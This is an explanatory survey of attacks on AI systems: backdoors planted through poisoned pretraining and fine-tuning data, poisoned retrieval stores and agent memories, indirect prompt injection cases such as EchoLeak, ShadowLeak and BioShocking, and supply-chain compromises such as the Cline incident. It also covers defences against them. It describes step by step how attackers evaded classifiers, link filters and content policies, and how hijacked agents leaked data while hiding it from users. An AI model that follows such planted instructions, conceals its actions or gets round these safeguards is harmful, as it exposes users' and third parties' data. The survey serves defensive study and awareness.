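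Whether later training removes the poison also depends on what the attacker planted. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data outlasted later training when the goal was to produce gibberish, plant false beliefs or steal a system's instructions. A backdoor meant to switch off safety rules persisted less well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got weaker results for beliefs in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a 0.1% share, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models lost more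 of the bias than small ones. Clean training may overwrite an opinion that ordinary questions touch on but leave intact a rule that matters only when a trigger appears.

In January 2025 the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and colleagues published a simulated attack in *Nature Medicine*, in which they added false medical text, written by AI, to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of medically harmful answers. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The researchers also showed how an attacker could hide a fake article in the invisible code of a web page, where a program that collects training text would find it but a human visitor would not. One of their examples was an invented study on the safety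 of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

No patient was involved, and a doctor would reject that last claim at once. A slightly wrong dose or a missing drug interaction would be harder to spot. The person harmed might be a patient who never used the model but whose doctor relied on it.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on far fewer examples, often thousands instead of billions. Some of these examples come from contractors, public collections or users, which gives attackers another way to corrupt the model.

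An attacker may need only a few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 training examples of refusals to harmful requests (2%) produced a backdoor that worked on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger. A further round of training on clean data about which answers people prefer then disabled it.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters. They trained agents to upload the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Above roughly 1,000, the backdoor was usually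 installed, whatever the share. This threshold is far above 90, so it seems to depend on the behaviour and the training method.

Clean examples still helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor from firing without its trigger. Among models with a working backdoor, 31 of 36 almost never fired without the trigger when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduced an older attack and found that a lower share of poisoned data made the backdoor stealthier but weaker. That need not conflict with a rule based on the number of poisoned examples, because lowering their share of a fixed-size dataset also lowers their number.

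A backdoor's success depends on which training examples are poisoned as well as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoors, success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. There are about 10²¹ ways to pick nine examples from 900, too many to test, so they trained a small model on a few hundred test runs to predict which sets would work. This method beat the best existing selection methods by 30 percentage points on average. A company that tests its defences only against randomly chosen poison may therefore badly underestimate what a careful attacker can do.

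Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone kept answering in English. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

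A small regression model offers an explanation. Suppose the strength of the German habit is

h = w₁ · (the task is number lists) + w₂ · (the name is Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In the poisoned examples both are true and h should be 1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data, and training tends to favour w₁. A later question about holidays involves no number lists, and the habit does not appear. The clean lists have h = 0 without the name, which forces w₁ towards 0 and w₂ towards 1. The name alone then brings out the German. This result extends to an image classifier with mislabelled digits, where adding clean images raised the backdoor's success from 9.8% to 60.5%.

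### Poisoned documents and memories

Many AI systems use retrieval after training. They search a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and add them to the model's input. An attacker who can edit the collection can plant a passage there to change the model's answers without altering its weights. The passage must rank high enough for the search to select it, and its content must cause the model to give the answer the attacker wants.

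*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) summarises the PoisonedRAG experiment, in which researchers planted five documents for each question they targeted. The system gave the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Five documents is far fewer than 250, but each set affects only one question, and the attack ends when the operator deletes them. Shared company wikis and public help forums would be natural targets, since many people can edit them.

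Some agents also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier tasks that they consult during later ones. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false records in the stores of three agents: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered factual questions and one that handled health records. They designed a trigger phrase that made the agents retrieve the planted records, and reported an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than about 1%. The attack requires the ability to write to the store directly, which is a strong assumption for a private agent but more plausible when many users share the store.

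Memory also allows an attack to cause harm long after it is planted. Suppose an office agent reads a document containing a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves the note to memory. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay that supplier's invoice, and the agent sends the money to the criminal's account. By then the user may have forgotten the document, and nothing in the payment request looks suspicious. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, treats this delay between planting and activation as a recurring feature. Investigators who examine only the session in which the harm happened will miss the cause.

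A backdoor in the weights can stay dormant even longer. Pallakonda and colleagues built agents with a date trigger, and these agents would have behaved well through any amount of testing before 2026.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers ran all the experiments so far on their own copies of models or on test systems. There is better evidence on whether real attackers could poison training data than on whether they have harmed anyone by doing so.

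Access can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned web images, through the purchase of expired web addresses. An attacker might also post comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

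0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of the sampled web pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. At these rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the data, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. These figures come from a simulation on stored web pages, and some of the sites may block automated posting. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less text than the 250 documents in the 2025 study.

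The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which led some analysts to suspect that they are meant for the programs that collect text for AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

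In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the idea that the network had corrupted the models. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. These references mostly appeared in answers on obscure topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

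Neither result demonstrates poisoned training data, because a chatbot with web search can find a Pravda article in its search results seconds before it answers. To show that the network had changed a model's weights, researchers would have to turn search off and compare the model with one trained without the network's pages, which outsiders can rarely do. The case for poisoned search results is stronger, although citing a propaganda site because nothing else covers the topic is also an ordinary weakness of search. Some artists do openly poison their own images, to spoil models that companies train on them without permission.

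### Filtering, provenance and detection

Developers already filter training text, but mostly for quality. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of planted comments and 7.2% of natural ones survived the filters, so the filters removed planted comments only slightly more often than natural ones. Having a language model rewrite the text before training removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, presumably because a faithful paraphrase of a false sentence is still false.

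Filters have little to detect when a backdoor is hidden in ordinary prose, and they had nothing to detect in the lists of numbers used in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues also point out that auditing one dataset at a time can miss a backdoor. A developer who trained a test model on the suspicious lists alone would have found no German and approved them, but the backdoor would have appeared in a model trained on those lists and the clean ones together. The TrojAI report adds that simple searches for unusual examples failed to stop poisoning of the preference data that developers use to shape an assistant's answers.

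Provenance records describe where each item came from, who could edit it and when it changed. With these, a developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare two copies of a page and flag new comments. Graf and colleagues propose both measures but tested neither. A digital fingerprint of each image, taken when a dataset's publisher first listed it, would reveal the change if somebody later bought the web address and replaced the picture. A fingerprint would not detect text that was false from the start. Records would help most after an attack, when the operator has to find and remove everything from one source. Deleting that material may be enough to clean a document collection or a memory, but a trained model may need to be retrained.

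Developers can also search the finished model for a backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to do this, as the medical study found. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the larger of the two models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original across 18 benchmarks, even though it uploaded credentials on more than 99% of triggered requests. The agents' replies didn't reveal the backdoor either. In the main test they never mentioned the upload, because the training examples hadn't.

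Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that did work. One was to turn up the randomness of the model's output until the hidden command leaked out without its trigger. This requires a copy of the weights, and an attacker can make it harder. At one setting, extra training roughly halved the leakage, from 1.28% to 0.66% of ordinary requests. Another method compares the suspect's weights with those of a clean model built by the same recipe, which is realistic for a large platform that distributes models but not for most users. (Files that a dishonest publisher has tampered with are also a problem of suppliers.)

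The most practical method checks each action before it runs, without inspecting the model. A small classifier sorts the agent's commands by danger, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies the most dangerous ones. In a test on about 10,000 commands, this monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms daily. However, all the malicious commands in the test were the same upload, so the test shows that the monitor consistently caught one attack, but not how it would handle a different one.

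Checking outputs can also help when a model has learned false information. In a simulation, Oermann's team caught 91.9% of the harmful content by comparing the medical claims in a model's answers with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. That figure does not count false alarms, and a doctor who gets too many may stop reading the warnings.

Much of the advice on defending agents in general is untested. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source recommended a particular safeguard against a particular attack, but found a direct assessment of whether it worked in only 278 of them.

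## Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

The easiest way to get a false record into an agent's memory is to put it in a message that the agent will process anyway. This is indirect prompt injection, the attack in which hidden lines in an email made the office worker's assistant leak contracts. An attacker can use an email, a web page or a shared document, and a printed sign may work against a robot with a camera.

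### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions (s), the user's request (u) and any document the system has fetched (d) as one text, and calculates

p(a | s, u, d)

which is the probability of each possible continuation a, given everything before it. Nothing in this calculation fixes who is entitled to give orders. Developers do put special markers between the parts and train models to give s and u more weight than d. But a marker is one more token, and training determines its effect, as it does for every other token. Training can make it unlikely that a sentence in d will redirect the model, but it offers no guarantee.

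Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that nothing a visitor types into a name field can become part of the command. A language model can't work this way, because it has to combine the document with the request to do anything useful. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that natural language is too flexible for the strict format checks that programs apply to structured data.

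Labelling every sentence with its source would not solve the problem either, because people often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. A user might ask it to install a program by following the manual, or to work through a colleague's to-do list. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would fail at both tasks. Whether it should treat a sentence as an instruction or as information depends on what the user wanted, and the wording may not show which it is.

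In their review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le and colleagues classed 57 distinct attacks as prompt injection. Of these, 56 exploited how a model interprets its input or follows instructions, though that figure partly reflects how they defined the class. 52 of them took effect as soon as the agent processed the attacker's text, so a warning a minute later may be too late.

### From a planted sentence to a loss

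Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to compare forty applications for a job. At the foot of one CV, in tiny, pale type, the applicant has added an instruction to send all the other CVs to an outside address. The agent opens every attachment, so the model's input contains the text of all forty CVs along with the recruiter's request. The model would otherwise plan to read the CVs, compare them and write a table, but the planted line may lead it to add a step, emailing the other 39 CVs to that address. If it does, the software around the model sends the email from the recruiter's account.

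Truong-Le and colleagues divide attacks on agents into six stages: insertion, exposure, interpretation, action, persistence and recovery. In the recruiter's case, persistence could mean that the agent saves a note to copy the same email address on all future applications, so the leak would continue even after somebody deleted the CV. Recovery would be difficult because the mail log shows only that the recruiter's own account sent some files. The attack harms the other 39 applicants, who never used the agent and may never learn that a stranger has their home addresses.

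The theft required an agent that had access to private data, processed content from someone untrusted, and could send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without untrusted content the attacker can't get instructions to the agent. If the agent can't send data out, a planted line can still spoil the comparison of candidates, but it can't make the agent leak the CVs.

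These conditions apply only to theft. An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do serious damage without revealing anything.

The route by which stolen data leaves is also easy to overlook, because many ordinary functions send data. When a program loads a picture from the web, it sends the picture's address to a server, and that address can include extra text, such as a password. Whoever runs the server can then read the password in its log.

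### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Copilot could read an employee's emails and files, anyone could send that employee an email, and Copilot's answers could contain pictures. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

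According to Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, the attack had to get past three safeguards. The first was a classifier that checked incoming content for injected instructions. An email openly addressed to Copilot would probably have triggered it, so the researchers worded theirs as a routine business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related, such as a current project. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email, adding its text to the model's input alongside the company's internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive details and writing them into a web address in its answer.

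A second safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language, where the address comes straight after the link's text. It missed a less common form that puts the address on a separate line further down. An attacker could use this form to get a link into the answer, but the employee would still have to click it. The researchers removed the need for a click by having Copilot use the same form for an image, which the program displaying the answer loaded automatically.

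The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load material. It blocked pictures from the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews of any web address it received. The researchers pointed the picture at that service, which contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data in the address. The email had also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

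Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question, which is a normal use of the product. An earlier flaw in Copilot did require a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

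Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked this way, so "real-world" in Reddy and Gujral's subtitle, which calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, applies only to the product.

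A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request never passed through the user's browser, and a company monitoring its own computers could have missed the theft. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

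### Browser agents in the summer of 2026

A browser agent clicks and types on web pages for its user, so it tends to meet all three conditions. It may run in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and work accounts, it visits pages that strangers wrote, and it can submit forms.

In June 2026 the security company LayerX demonstrated an attack called BioShocking on six browser agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, describes a malicious web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once an agent had solved the puzzle, it received a further instruction, to visit a second address and bring back the text it found in a box there. The second address forwarded the agent to GitHub, a site where developers store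 code and where the victim was signed in to a work account. There, all six agents copied a harmless text file, which LayerX had used in place of real login credentials, and sent it to the attacker.

LayerX says that an agent stops following its safety limits once it is convinced that its surroundings are fictional. A simpler explanation may be that the model's input by then contained a series of rewarded wrong answers, which could have made another broken rule a more likely continuation. The demonstration does not show which explanation is right. LayerX reports that the attack worked on every product but gives no success rate. OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX said the patch failed.

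In July another company, Manifold Security, disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome that involved no injected text. The extension carries out nine fixed tasks when the user clicks a certain button on claude.ai. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension and confirmed that it never checked whether a person had made the click. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore fake the click.

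By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 in this case. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately, and Manifold scored the severity at 9.6. Its demonstration showed the extension accepting a forged click but did not show stolen mail reaching an attacker. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and it was still unpatched eight releases later, on 14 July.

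Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups this case with three other attacks from the same ten days and argues that all four share one flaw. That is true only in the broad sense that each agent acted on a request its user had not made. The Chrome flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, and one line of code to reject forged clicks would have helped. Better separation of instructions and data would not have, because Anthropic had already stopped other programs from passing Claude their own text, and the model followed its fixed prompt exactly.

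### Planting a memory by email

The AgentPoison experiment on agent memory assumed that an attacker could write to the memory store directly. Two studies from July 2026 dropped that assumption and showed that an email could be enough to tamper with an agent's memory.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply to the user revealed nothing about this, and the memory changed what the agent did in a later session. They used a real email server and mixed one malicious email into an inbox of harmless ones. The attacker could send nothing else and got no feedback from the victim's agent.

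To write such emails, the team built an imitation agent and trained a language model against it, rewarding emails that got the agent to save the false memory without mentioning it in its reply. They then tested the emails on 56 cases not used in training, with one email per case. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present, the attack succeeded in 49 cases (87.5%) on GPT-5.4 and 40 cases (71.4%) on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked the agent to check the mail, it succeeded in 42 and 27 cases, respectively. The emails also worked on agents designed differently from the imitation, with success rates above 80% for scheduled checks.

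By contrast, five kinds of handwritten attack never succeeded on either of these models, so a company that tested its assistant only with handwritten examples would have measured a success rate of zero. When a user had asked MiniMax-M2.5 to check the mail, it saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4%, because the model tended to include its working notes in the reply. This older weakness gave users a chance to notice the attack, and they have less chance with models that keep such notes out of their replies.

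Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied office assistants that routinely store what they process. In one example, an attacker's email says that a colleague has a new email address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% later affected the agents' behaviour. The 98% figure is unsurprising for agents that keep nearly everything. The 60% figure matters more for harm, because a memory has no effect unless the agent retrieves it.

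Attackers can use web pages as well as email. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that an agent can store hidden text from a web page as fact and still trust it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

| Attack | What the attacker controlled | What the victim did | What was at stake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
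| EchoLeak | One email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Emails and files that Copilot could read | Demonstration, fixed in May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | One email | Ran Deep Research with Gmail connected | Sensitive messages in the inbox | Demonstration, fixed in August 2025 |
| BioShocking | A web page | Let an agent use the page while signed in to GitHub | Login credentials (a stand-in file in the test) | Demonstration on six products |
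| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | Installed that extension and, in the default mode, approved the task | Unrequested reading of mail, a document and the calendar | Demonstration, unpatched on 14 July 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One email | Let an agent check the inbox, then made a related request later | Any later decision that used the false memory | Laboratory test |
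| Torres and colleagues | One email | Let an agent process the mail, then made a related request later | Misdirected messages, leaked information or wrong answers | Laboratory test |

All six were the work of researchers, unlike the Cline incident of February 2026, in which tampered software reached users of a coding assistant.

### How often injections succeed

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, which are safety reports on its new models. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the February 2026 card, and Digital Applied (2026) did the same for Claude Fable 5 in June. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

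| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code in a restricted setting | 0% in 200 attempts |
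| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code, attacks that adapt | 2.09%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Fable 5 | Writing code, attacks that adapt | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-5.4 | False memory, scheduled inbox check | 87.5%, one email per case |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | False memory, scheduled inbox check | 71.4%, one email per case |

An attack's success rate depends as much on the attack as on the model. Opus 4.6 blocked every attempt in one coding test, while attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 2.09% of the time in another, probably because they were stronger. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more fairly because both faced the same kind of test, and the rate for Fable 5 was about a fifth of the rate for Opus 4.8. The task also matters, since Opus 4.6 was far more vulnerable when it controlled a screen than when it wrote code.

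Later models have held steady or improved further. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

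Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1% and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

or about 63%. For a success rate p and n attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

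Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed. With Opus 4.5's single-attempt success rate of 4.7%, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, it predicts nearly 100% after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

The gap probably arises because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task out of ten and never on the other nine, the average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the weak one, but the overall success rate is only 10%, not the 63% given by the formula. Resending a failed message also adds little, since a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. But an attacker who improves later attempts by learning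 from failures may do better than the formula predicts.

If an attacker sends the same email to 10,000 employees' AI assistants, and it has a 1% chance of working on each, it will compromise 100 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence affects only how much the result varies around that average. If all the assistants use the same model, the email could work on almost all of them or almost none.

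### Training and detection

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it processes. This leaves the assistant's functions intact, and the fall from 2.09% to 0.41% suggests that work on the model itself can help a good deal. But training only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and it may not protect against new attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested their emails on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, and it still saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases.

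A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that either looks for injected instructions before the main model reads them or checks the agent's actions. In the same study, the detector DataSentinel missed 91.6% of the malicious emails. AgentDoG, which examines the agent's actions, missed 93.5% of attacks on one kind of agent and 40.4% on another. An email that makes a false claim about someone's preferences or address can look much like an ordinary one, so a detector may have little to find.

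Both defences are also weaker because attackers can adapt to them. An attacker who knows or guesses how a filter works can keep rewording a message until it passes, and this approach has defeated many published filters. EchoLeak's email passed Microsoft's classifier because the researchers who wrote it knew what kind of wording the classifier would flag. Filters still have some value against careless attackers, and the safeguards on Opus 4.6 cut an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that relied on such safeguards alone would still be compromised more than half the time by an attacker that persistent.

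Because a planted memory may do harm only later, Torres and colleagues propose screening memories twice, before the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. They tested three levels of strictness for saving, each with and without the second check, and report that the screening sharply reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping outside text in labels and instructing the model never to obey what is inside them. They describe this as a hard separation that could have blocked EchoLeak. But the labels are part of the same stream of text, and whether the model follows them depends on its training. A hard separation has to be enforced by ordinary software outside the model.

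### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, provides such a separation. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models, with a conventional program between them and the tools.

The first model receives only the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. It writes the whole plan as a short computer program before the system opens any email or document. The second model processes the untrusted material and extracts what the plan requires, such as a date or an address. It cannot use any tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it send anything. The conventional program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks those records against security rules before every action.

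In the recruiter's case, the plan would be to open the forty CVs, extract each candidate's experience and write a table. The planted line arrives after the plan is complete, so it cannot add an email. If the recruiter had asked the agent to send the best candidate's CV to the head of sales, the plan would include an email. The rules could then require the recipient's address to come from the company's directory, which would block an address that came from a CV.

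Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The proof holds however an attack is worded, a guarantee that no filter can offer.

The proof guarantees only that the rules hold, so somebody still has to write rules that block the theft without making the agent keep asking the user for permission. CaMeL also can't stop planted text from distorting an answer. For example, a sentence planted in a CV could still cause the second model to report ten years of experience that the applicant doesn't have. And the approach doesn't work for some requests, such as "do whatever is on Anna's list", because nobody can write a complete plan without first reading the list.

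### Limiting what the agent can do

The remaining approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. For theft, this can mean removing one of the three conditions it requires. An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need access to the user's mail. An agent that sorts incoming mail may need to read it, but it doesn't need to load pictures from unknown servers or send anything. A company can enforce these limits in ordinary software, so that they apply regardless of how an email is worded.

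The limits have to be complete, however. Copilot could not send email by itself, and Microsoft had restricted the domains from which it could load pictures, but one permitted service could contact any address. Whoever writes such a list needs to check what else each item on it can reach.

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions. In Claude for Chrome, this approval step kept the forged click from reading anything by itself, and turning approval off raised the flaw's severity from high to critical. LayerX wants browser agents to ask before they read from any account where the user is signed in. This would have interrupted the GitHub theft, although a user who sees thirty such requests a day may stop reading them. Truong-Le and colleagues add that an agent under attack may give a misleading reason for its request, or split a harmful action into steps that each look harmless.

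Researchers had directly tested only 278 of the 660 pairs of attack and safeguard in the review. Protection was strong in 32 of these, partial in 107 and limited in 139. "Strong" meant that few attacks still succeeded under the conditions of the test. Tests had therefore found strong protection for fewer than 5% of all 660 pairs. These labels involved judgement, and the two people who first coded the safeguards agreed on their status only 73% of the time. The figures cover published research up to July 2026, not the safeguards companies use.

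The research also focuses mostly on preventing or detecting attacks. Of the 452 safeguards in the review, 247 aim to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Only 48 limit the damage, 14 repair what the attacker changed, and 2 deal with recovery. A recruiter who found the planted line a month later would have plenty of advice on how to block the next one, but little on how to find out which CVs had already leaked, whom to warn and what the agent had saved to its memory.

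## Compromise through suppliers and surrounding software

An AI system inherits the weaknesses of everything it loads or connects to, and its developers usually wrote only a small part of it. An attacker who alters a component that thousands of assistants load, such as a code package or a model file, can reach all of them with a single change, whereas a line planted in a CV can mislead one recruiter's assistant.

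A coding assistant on a programmer's computer has many suppliers. Its developers use packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A build pipeline, a series of automated jobs on a server, combines these packages with the developers' own code and uploads each new release. The assistant may load a model file that another company trained. Users can add skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts, or connect the assistant to tool servers, which are programs that carry out tasks such as searching a database. Hosting software runs the model and keeps users' accounts separate.

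Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attacks on this software are often more practical than calculating adversarial examples, provided the attacker can get into the system. A simplified chain from supplier to end user looks like this:

package author → registry → build pipeline → marketplace → programmer's computer → programmer's own software → its users

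An altered package can enter every product that depends on it, and an altered release of a product goes to everyone who installs or updates it. If the victims are programmers, the attacker may also steal the passwords they use to publish their own software, then use them to release altered versions of that software.

In October 2026 attackers used compromised GitHub access tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many language models. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the versions appeared on both PyPI and Docker. Attackers can sometimes succeed without such access by copying a package's name. In late 2022 someone uploaded a package to PyPI called "torchtriton", the name of a component of test versions of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. According to Smith and Ingram, the standard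 installer installed the PyPI copy instead of the real one, and the copy collected usernames, settings and files from people's home folders.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an AI bot to their public code repository on GitHub, where users report bugs by opening an "issue". The bot used Anthropic's Claude and was supposed to investigate each issue and reply. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and it could run commands on the server it ran on.

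The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that month that this could let a stranger publish new versions of Cline (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). The bot's software copied each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could write a title that read like an error message and asked Claude to install a helper package. Installing a package can automatically run a script that comes with it, before Claude can inspect the script. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude installed the package every time.

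The bot's server held no credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache, which keeps files to speed up later jobs, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite cached files, but it deletes the least recently used ones once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real files, then put altered ones in their place. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day, which made the attack much harder.

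At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. The job had access to three tokens, which work like passwords for publishing releases: one for npm and two for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension. The tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users install, because the sites tied them to a publisher or package rather than to a type of release.

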